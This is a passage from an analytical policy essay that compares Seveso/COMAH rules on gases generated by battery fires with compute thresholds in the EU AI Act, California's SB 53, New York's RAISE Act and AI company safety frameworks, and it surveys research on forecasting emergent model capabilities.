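German practice favours adding up the fractions, as Woiwode and Brückner did for the toxic gases from a fire at the Brandenburg battery store. There is also a textual argument for this. The phrase about qualifying quantities comes at the end of a sentence that also covers substances actually on the site. If the phrase restricted those substances too, no stock below its threshold would count as present, and the summation rule would have nothing to add. The phrase could therefore be shorthand for the thresholds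 as Annex I applies them, including the summation rule.

The purpose of the rule supports including generated substances in the sum more strongly than the wording does. People downwind of a fire breathe all its gases at once, so the case for summing them is stronger than for stocks in separate tanks. Without a sum, the gap that Note 4 closes for stored substances would stay open for generated ones.

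Neither European nor British guidance says whether generated substances may bring a site into scope through the summation rule. The Seveso Expert Group explains the rule without mentioning them, and HSE does not address the question. Until the Court of Justice rules, an operator who tests each gas alone has the better legal argument, based on the Directive's wording, though an authority that adds the gases together has the better safety argument, given the Directive's purpose.

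If authorities do add generated substances to the inventory, they should take more care when those substances decide the tier. In the invented site's sum, 0.96 comes from stock that an inspector can weigh, and the other 0.09 comes from default yields that could be several times too high for the site's goods. Before accepting that it is covered, the operator could reasonably ask to replace the defaults with figures based on the composition of its own goods or on fire tests of them.

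## The dispute over whether battery storage sites fall under the rule

On the invented site, stored chemicals had already brought the total close to 1, and fire gases only pushed it over the threshold. At a battery storage site, fire gases could make up nearly all of the total. Such a site holds rows of containers or cabinets full of lithium-ion cells, which store electricity when demand is low and return it to the grid when demand is high. Annex I sets no qualifying quantity for batteries, but it does for several gases that burning batteries give off.

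Fordham and Melville argued in 2022 that large battery sites should therefore come under the loss-of-control rule. The British government answers that COMAH does not cover batteries because they are manufactured articles, not substances. Edmund Fordham, a physicist and chartered engineer, was not neutral. He opposed Sunnica, a large solar and battery project in eastern England, and took part in its public examination.

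### What a failing battery gives off

A lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, heating itself much as ICMESA's batch did. Overcharging, a manufacturing fault, a collision or a nearby fire can start it. The heat sets off further reactions inside the cell and can then trigger thermal runaway in neighbouring cells.

These fires are hard to put out because water cannot reach the cells, according to the *Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS) Position Statement* from the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), which speaks for Britain's fire services. The burning batteries also produce oxygen, and they can reignite after the flames have gone. A fire in Liverpool in 2020 lasted three days. Crews often let the batteries burn and protect whatever is around them, partly because water used on the fire would run off contaminated.

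The gases include hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which are both flammable and can explode if they collect inside a container. Hydrogen fluoride, which is toxic and highly corrosive, comes mainly from the lithium salt in the electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between a cell's electrodes. With the most common salt, heat and moisture produce it in two steps:

LiPF₆ → LiF + PF₅

PF₅ + H₂O → POF₃ + 2 HF

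Ramboll's *BESS Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2024), a consultancy report published by the Californian city of Morro Bay, treats hydrogen fluoride as the main hazardous pollutant in a battery fire. The study *Environmental impact of lithium-ion BESS incidents compared to other types of fires* began amid public concern about fires such as the one at Moss Landing, California, in January 2025. It describes a significant gap in knowledge about how these fires affect public health.

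### From gas yields to battery capacity

Fordham and Melville started from the amount of gas a failing battery releases per unit of electricity it can store, and worked out the capacity at which a site would reach the legal thresholds. The sum is a single division:

capacity = Q / y

Q is the qualifying quantity of the gas and y is its yield. A yield of 1 milligram per watt-hour equals 1 kilogram per megawatt-hour (MWh).

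Hydrogen fluoride has a binding classification in acute toxicity category 1 for skin contact, which puts it in H1, where the thresholds are 5 and 20 tonnes. The amount a battery fire produces is much less certain. Larsson and colleagues burned several types of commercial cell and reported in 2017 that they produced between 20 and 200 mg per watt-hour, a range that implies a tenfold difference in the battery capacity needed to reach either threshold.

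| Hydrogen fluoride yield | Capacity that reaches the lower tier | Capacity that reaches the upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg/Wh | 250 MWh | 1,000 MWh |
| 200 mg/Wh | 25 MWh | 100 MWh |

Sunnica's plans are well above all four figures. The project will have about 2,400 MWh of batteries, according to Burwell Parish Council (2025), which represents a nearby village. If every cell burned, the batteries would generate between 48 and 480 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride.

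The other gases would add to the totals. Hydrogen is a named substance with a lower-tier quantity of 5 tonnes. If 2,400 MWh of batteries failed completely, they would release that much at a yield of only about 2 mg per watt-hour. Reaching the 50-tonne threshold for carbon monoxide as a toxic gas would take about 21 mg per watt-hour. Hydrogen that has burned can no longer explode, so an operator who counted all the hydrogen would have to assume that it escaped without catching fire.

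The table assumes that all the batteries in the stated capacity fail. No one expects a fire to consume all of Sunnica, where pv magazine's *500 MW solar plus storage project faces legal threat in the UK* (2024) puts the battery area at 33 hectares. But at the higher yield, burning only 1% of the batteries would reach the lower tier, and burning about 4% would reach the upper. At the lower yield, the shares are about 10% and 42%. The case for putting Sunnica in the lower tier is therefore fairly strong if fire can spread between containers, and depends on the yield if it can't. As with warehouse smoke, these tonnages overstate what would be in the air at any one time.

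### How much of the site would burn

It is easy to foresee that a battery might catch fire. Fires at storage sites are rare, but they have happened in South Korea, Belgium, Arizona, California and Liverpool, and an average person who knew this would believe that another could happen. Many newer sites use lithium iron phosphate cells, which withstand heat better than the main alternative. NFCC's *Grid scale energy storage system planning* (2025), a guide for fire services, reproduces advice that these cells make thermal runaway less likely but do not rule it out.

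It is harder to judge how far a fire would spread, and the fire chiefs' guidance gives little support for relying on automatic devices. It advises against depending on gas detectors alone to predict or prevent a runaway. It also says that suppression systems have little effect inside a cell and are mainly useful for stopping a fire in other electrical equipment from reaching the batteries. An operator under Germany's KAS-43 test could therefore install a detector and a suppression system that were fully independent of each other and still have no good reason to exclude the gas from the first container.

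Distance and walls are more promising. Since 2018, manufacturers have moved towards smaller cabinets, which limit how many cells one thermal runaway can reach, and they increasingly design them so that a fire burns out inside. The fire chiefs want developers to show how they will confine a fire to the cabinet where it began, and suggest asking whether anyone has tested the equipment at full scale.

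Ramboll took a similar approach. Its analysis assumes that every active control fails but that barriers such as insulating layers and the walls between enclosures work as designed. This assumption comes from US Environmental Protection Agency guidance. The consultants for the Brandenburg battery store relied on walls and gaps in the same way. Both analyses are more defensible than counting either the whole site or nothing, but their results depend on evidence from fire tests. An operator without such evidence has little basis for assuming that a fire would stop at one cabinet.

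### Articles and substances

These estimates are irrelevant if the law disregards batteries. In a parliamentary answer in July 2021, a British minister said the government's position was that it does.

The argument rests on how CLP treats articles. In European chemicals law, an article is an object whose shape, surface or design determines its function more than its chemical composition does. A lithium-ion cell fits that description reasonably well, since its chemicals would not store electricity without the cell's structure. CLP classifies substances and mixtures but, with few exceptions, not articles. A battery therefore has no hazard category and so no qualifying quantity.

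The same reasoning does not exempt chlorine in a steel cylinder. The cylinder is only packaging for the chlorine, which buyers take out and use, whereas nobody buys a battery to extract the electrolyte.

Those who want battery sites covered reply that the legal status of the battery matters only when the operator counts what is on the site or expected there. The loss-of-control limb covers dangerous substances that an accident may generate, and hydrogen fluoride is a dangerous substance whatever it came from. Ten tonnes of it would do the same harm whether it came from a battery or a drum of chemicals.

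This is a good reply to the minister's answer, but it does not settle the dispute, because the loss of control must occur in an installation. If batteries are not dangerous substances, a field of battery containers may be no more an installation or a place of storage, in the directive's sense, than a furniture warehouse is. Charging batteries could count as a process even if keeping them is not storage, but it would still have to take place in an installation.

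So the wording probably supports the government's reading, though the minister gave only part of the reason. The rule's purpose supports the opposite reading, because the hazard to neighbours does not depend on whether the starting material counts as an article under CLP.

The government's reading has a practical advantage. About 400 electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries hold 24 MWh in total, so at the highest measured yield a full multi-storey car park could approach the lower tier. Phones, power tools and electric bicycles in a distribution centre would raise the same problem. Excluding articles spares all these businesses the calculation. But it also leaves out the sites with the largest concentrations of batteries, which a legislature could quite easily distinguish from car parks if it wanted to cover them.

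German practice shows that the articles argument does not have to settle whether the rule applies. The developer in Brandenburg commissioned a sum of the gases its batteries would generate, while a British developer who relied on the 2021 answer would have had no reason to do so. The same batteries could therefore lead to a fire-spread assessment in Germany and to nothing under the equivalent British law, although both laws implement the same definition.

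Most disputes under the loss-of-control rule are about whether an accident is realistic. With batteries, both sides can agree that one is, and even on roughly how much gas it would produce, but still disagree about whether the rule applies.

### Northern Ireland and the Sunnica examination

Northern Ireland has its own safety regulator and its own version of the COMAH regulations. Official statements there about battery sites have changed, and the regulator commissioned a hazard assessment from the engineering consultancy Atkins. Such an assessment can establish which substances a fire would release and how far they would travel, but not whether gas from an article counts under the law.

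In England, Fordham argued the point at the Sunnica examination. Besides COMAH, a site may need hazardous substances consent under planning law. In March 2023 the examiners asked about a passage in national energy policy that lets a developer leave that consent until after the project's main permission. Fordham (2023) replied within a week in *D11 Request for further information from the ExA*.

The main permission settles where the batteries may go, so an authority that considers the hazardous substances later has less room to ask for a different location. At Sunnica, that authority might also not know how many batteries to consider. The developer argued against any upper limit on battery capacity, and according to Burwell Parish Council the final order contains none. Without that limit, nobody could work out the site's tier from the order.

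The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, approved the project on 12 July 2024, although the examiners had recommended that the government refuse it. His decision allows Sunnica to be built but does not determine whether COMAH will apply, which the operator and the regulator still have to settle. pv magazine reported in August 2024 that local councils were threatening a legal challenge.

The consent was still in force in 2026. *Sunnica Energy Farm* (2026), a government decision notice, records that the energy secretary approved a minor change to the consent on 21 May, which concerned cabling at a substation rather than the batteries. Work on the project had not begun, according to Cambridgeshire County Council's *Sunnica Energy Farm*. No court appears to have ruled on whether the loss-of-control rule covers battery storage.

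### Other ways to regulate the sites

HSE now publishes advice for people who design, install or operate battery storage. In it, HSE lists general duties to protect workers and the public, along with rules on explosive atmospheres, electrical safety and construction, and tells operators that they will manage the risks if they comply. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits COMAH, so an operator who read it would be unlikely to conclude that they might have to produce a safety report.

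HSE's advice to battery site operators is in some tension with the articles argument. It tells operators of sites with 25 tonnes or more of dangerous substances to notify the local fire service and put up signs. The regulations that require this warning to firefighters have their own definitions, so there is no formal contradiction. Still, HSE evidently expects some battery sites to hold dangerous substances in bulk, while the government's position is that the batteries contain none for the purpose of COMAH.

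Leaving the sites outside COMAH also affects who examines the plans. HSE says planners should consult it only about proposals near existing major-hazard sites, pipelines and licensed explosives sites, so it has no regular part in deciding where batteries go. Planners do not have to consult fire services on ordinary battery applications either, and nobody has to respond to the fire services' comments. The fire chiefs say they want their advice answered, but are not asking for a formal right to be consulted.

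Much construction depends on these arrangements. In January 2025 Britain had more than 100 battery sites, with about 90 under construction, 700 more granted planning permission and 518 applications waiting. Hansard's *Battery Energy Storage Sites* (2025) records that the MP John Milne secured a parliamentary debate in June on the need for legislation, during which another member cited a fire that year at Kilwinning in Scotland. In October the fire chiefs' council warned that the expansion was outpacing safety standards and regulation.

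The most concrete proposal is to regulate battery storage outside Seveso, under the Environmental Permitting Regulations, which apply in England and Wales. The environment department opened a consultation on this in August 2025. The fire chiefs support it and want equivalent rules in Scotland and Northern Ireland. They expect permits to bring proper risk assessment, pollution control and better design. Permits could require these without anyone deciding whether a battery is an article, and could cover sites too small for Seveso's lower tier. A permit alone would not give neighbours the safety advice or tested external emergency plan that they would get beside an upper-tier Seveso site.

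If legislators wanted to bring large battery sites into the Seveso regime, they could follow Scottish planning law, which converts a threshold for a substance produced in an accident into one for the substances it forms from. They could list batteries in Annex I by storage capacity, which an inspector could check against a purchase order. Based on hydrogen fluoride alone, the lower-tier threshold would be between 25 and 250 MWh, and choosing a figure in that range would require fire tests on the large units that operators now install.

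## What AI laws and company frameworks count, and at what moment

Laws in the European Union and California already regulate AI by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This figure is much like a battery site's storage capacity, in that a developer can work it out from its plans before the model exists. AI companies' own safety frameworks depend mostly on the dangerous abilities a model shows in tests, which nobody can run until the model exists.

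### The AI Act's threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. These extra duties require the provider to test the model, assess and reduce the risks that may come from its development or use, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

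A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) in total. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July but left Article 51 and the duties that follow from it unchanged.

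The count covers everything the developer does to improve the model before release. It includes pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, as well as later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Developers commonly estimate the compute for pre-training with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ operations for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

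The Act adds up the compute used in all stages of one model's training but does not add models together. A developer with three models of 9 × 10²⁴ operations each has none above the threshold, whereas a Seveso operator would have to add up three such stocks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

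The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers criteria such as benchmark results, training data and the number of users. The provider of a model above the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the condition is met or after "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's recitals, developers reserve computing resources in advance and so can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, they should make this estimate before the main pre-training run begins. In the example above, a developer that planned the fine-tuning from the outset would have to notify the Commission at about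 the time training started. If it decided on the fine-tuning a year later, the two weeks would probably run from that decision.

However, the AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market (Article 2, consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer that intends to keep a model for its own staff may have nothing to notify, whatever the size of the training run.

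### Forecasts under the EU code of practice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which dates from July 2025, signatories agree to write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and to set risk tiers defined at least partly by what a model can do.

For those tiers, signatories must also estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must state their assumptions. Of all the rules in force, this one is closest in wording to Seveso III's "reasonable to foresee". Its effect is weaker, because the forecast goes into a planning document and doesn't itself place the future model in a tier.

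The code also has something like Annex I's list of dangers. For every model in the class, signatories assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also have to look for other risks. They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which they may define by the amount of training compute used, so some testing can happen while a model is still in training.

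### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, which is higher than the EU's. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other substantial modifications. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

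The law covers developers as well as models. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of compute. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training, much as a Seveso operator has to count a delivery due next month.

California's SB 53 places more duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of affiliated companies. All frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents, although Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes the law as applying to companies above the revenue threshold. Developers above it must also publish a safety framework that sets their own thresholds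 for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a "foreseeable and material" one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, these large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement covers a case the AI Act may miss, where a company uses a powerful model itself for months before selling it, or never sells it.

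The bill was broader at first. According to a California Assembly analysis, its supporters met objections by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, a $100 million revenue threshold, and coverage of models below the compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the resulting law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. It says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover.

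New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

An earlier version of the New York bill, from 2025, came closer to Seveso's approach in two ways. It added up a developer's spending on compute across all its frontier models, so several training runs could together pass the $100 million threshold. It would also have required a developer to have a safety protocol in place before training a model that would take it over that threshold. The bill also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger one's ability with a small part of the compute.

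California may extend its law to the training process. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals come from an expert group and a state agency, and would need legislation.

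### What the companies count

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on release (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The companies use automated tests, trials with human participants and expert opinion to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, but they have no formula for adding up the results.

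The early company frameworks used compute to decide when to test a model. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice the compute. The policy also set the test level below the danger level, to leave room for a model to improve before the next test. By 2025 Anthropic required a full assessment if effective compute had quadrupled or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

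Google DeepMind uses a comparable margin. Its framework has alert thresholds meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability before the company next tests it. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but did not establish that it had reached the critical level.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two capability levels. It required adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm. To apply the second rule, the company had to notice the capability while the model was still in development.

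| Rule | What it counts | What it adds together | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute above 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | All stages of one model's training | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross |
| SB 53 | Compute above 10²⁶; revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Training and later modifications; revenue of affiliates | Once training starts |
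| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | From January 2027, much the same as SB 53 |
| Company frameworks | Ability in tests | Nothing by formula | Usually after testing and before release |

### Safeguards for abilities nobody had confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it had not established that the model needed them. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model but not for Opus 4, and its policy treated a model as over the threshold unless the company could make a good enough case that it was not. Anthropic therefore added filters that block conversations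 about such weapons and strengthened the model's protection against theft.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

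In these cases the companies put the burden of proof where Germany's KAS-43 puts it for chemical operators, who count a substance unless they can exclude it. But Anthropic and OpenAI decided after training, when they had tested the model for weeks, while a chemical operator has to decide before the accident that would form the substance.

The safeguards of 2025 were also easy for the companies to adopt, because filters for a narrow set of topics inconvenience few customers and both companies could still release their products. Precaution is harder to keep up when the capability is broader or the remedy is to stop work. By early 2026, Anthropic found it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior AI researcher, and it relied partly on a survey of its own staff to conclude that the model could not.

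Anthropic rewrote its policy that February. It explained that models had come close to its thresholds without clearly passing them, so it was unsure what the thresholds required. It dropped its promise to pause training on its own if the required safeguards weren't ready, and it now publishes reports every few months on the overall risk from its models. The reports cover more than a yes-or-no threshold can, but they give outsiders less to hold the company to.

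### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The main argument for counting compute is that a developer knows the figure early. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easy to measure and to forecast at the start of development. They would use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. In theory, a direct estimate of risk would be the best trigger, but they consider such estimates still too unreliable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly argues that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and evaluation, and that the results should then inform the choice of safeguards.

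That resembles the defence of Seveso's tonnages as a simple test of scope. Compute is also related to ability, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls it a useful proxy for what models can do. A regulator can check a compute figure against records of chips and running time, whereas a capability test's result depends on how hard the tester tried to bring the ability out.

The evidence from 2026 is much less favourable. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The figure includes training after pre-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that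 the largest Claude models could still have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

So most of that year's Claude models were probably not frontier models under SB 53, and the law did not require Anthropic to publish a report before releasing them. If one larger model passed 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and needs a safety framework, but the law's duties for individual models would apply to only a few of the most advanced models. The EU's threshold is lower, so it covers more models.

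A fixed compute threshold lets through more and more able models, mainly because training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and with less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

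A fixed compute threshold also catches a growing number of ordinary models, because companies keep building larger data centres. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ floating-point operations by the end of 2028. They found that a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a much steadier number, about 15 a year. Developers would find a relative threshold harder to plan around, because it would depend on what their competitors had done.

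The former White House adviser David Sacks objected in November 2026 to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, arguing that it could burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the compute of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). By Kaplan's figures, the gap would be less than a factor of ten for most of the year's Claude models, which weakens the second point. The concern about smaller developers is more serious, but a revenue threshold like California's would address much of it.

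OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pre-training loss, another measure that developers can read while a model is still in training. It shows how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. Companies would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in training methods. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

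According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little, though the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and its share of the work in building new AI systems. At least the first two require a model that already exists.

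Toh and Jain suggest that high training compute should be enough to put a model in a stricter class, but that low compute should never be taken as proof that a model belongs in a lower one. The AI Act already works roughly like this, because the Commission can designate models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but nothing in SB 53 lets a regulator designate models below its compute threshold.

The Commission can also change the EU's figure through a delegated act, and the AI Act lists improvements in algorithms as a reason to do so. In California, the Assembly struck out the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will advise on them each year from 2027, and only the legislature can change them.

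## How well new AI capabilities can be foreseen

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, and can estimate closely from compute and data how well the model will predict text. It is much harder to foresee whether the model will have a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network. Testers may also miss an ability that a model has because they gave the model too little time or the wrong instructions.

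### Overall performance

Developers measure overall performance by the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They train a series of small models, plot the loss of each against its compute, and usually find that the points lie close to a curve:

loss ≈ E + A/Cᵇ

C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, and A and b are constants fitted to the small models. Extending the curve gives a forecast for a model that nobody has trained yet. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves have held while compute grew more than ten-million-fold. OpenAI said its methods for GPT-4 had "very predictable behavior across multiple scales", a remark that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) quote in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models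 with Scale Remained Elusive?*

A model's loss is a poor guide to its danger, because nobody can tell from its loss whether it can write working malware. Models with nearly the same loss can also perform considerably differently on particular tasks, as Liu and colleagues found in 2023 (cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026).

### The debate over sudden jumps

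Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

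Experts can misread a lack of improvement as models grow. In a test called Word in Context, a model must say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same general design and about eight times as much compute.

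In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If an addition counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores zero. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, they found that larger models got steadily closer to the right digits, as Quanta Magazine explains.

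Suppose a task has ten steps, a model succeeds at each independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole attempt. The model's chance of completing the task is then p¹⁰.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 95% raises overall success from 11% to 60%. At 50% per step, a tester who ran a hundred attempts would probably see every one fail and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

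*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version, in which an underlying score z rises smoothly with the scale s of the model:

z = a log s + b

If the benchmark reports only whether z is above a pass mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at that mark even though z changes gradually. The capability thresholds in company frameworks also turn a gradual improvement into a yes or a no.

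Forecasters can see a jump in completed attacks coming by measuring the separate steps. But an attack that fails at even one step doesn't reach its goal, so potential victims can face a sudden rise in harm even when the attackers' underlying skill improves smoothly.

### Jumps that scoring does not explain

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. On six of their tasks, the loss kept improving in small models while the scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise, and some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for.

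Later experiments support them in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, to test snapshots of models taken during training. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the truth. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level.

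*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition with different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers used to start a training run. On sums longer than those in training, the models' results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even when the score was continuous. If large models behave the same way, a developer could follow the same training plan twice and get the ability only once, so the best possible forecast would be a probability. Nobody has repeated a frontier training run often enough to test this.

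*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found abrupt changes in continuous measures such as word length and vocabulary, though these changes fall short of a dangerous ability. Scoring probably explains many of the reported jumps, but these results make it hard to believe it explains all of them.

### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated where model performance becomes hard to predict. They measured how closely results on individual questions followed training compute, using five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one benchmark of science questions, the probability of the correct answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they calculated the probability among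 only the answers offered, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

This is because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and its nearest rival 1%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure, did not restore the lost predictability, so the better scoring that the 2023 paper suggested doesn't always work. All three people who wrote that paper also worked on this one.

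Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data on using the loss of smaller models to forecast task performance. The results were close to the expected straight line in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the compute budget, without predicting the loss first, and reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows the fitted curve. Both findings can be right, because a developer who varies only the scale of one carefully controlled series of models has a much easier task than someone who combines results from many laboratories. But developers of frontier models often change their methods and data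 from one model to the next, which puts them closer to the harder case.

Forecasts improve once training is under way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier snapshots. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The standard curve does worse partly because accuracy stops improving with scale on some tasks and falls on a few.

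An average error of 2% is impressive for an exam score but leaves a lot of uncertainty over a long chain of steps. If a forecaster expects a success rate of 0.95 at each of ten steps and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97, the chance of completing all ten is between 48% and 74%.

Another approach is to combine the benchmark scores of many public models into a single scale of general ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* instead measures how well each model predicts the text of an expert's solution to a task, and uses this to rank models on unseen tasks. A developer can use the method to predict which of two models will be better at a task, but not whether either is good enough to be dangerous. The method also requires a record of an expert doing the task, and for a serious cyberattack someone would first have to produce that record.

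### Trends in hacking ability

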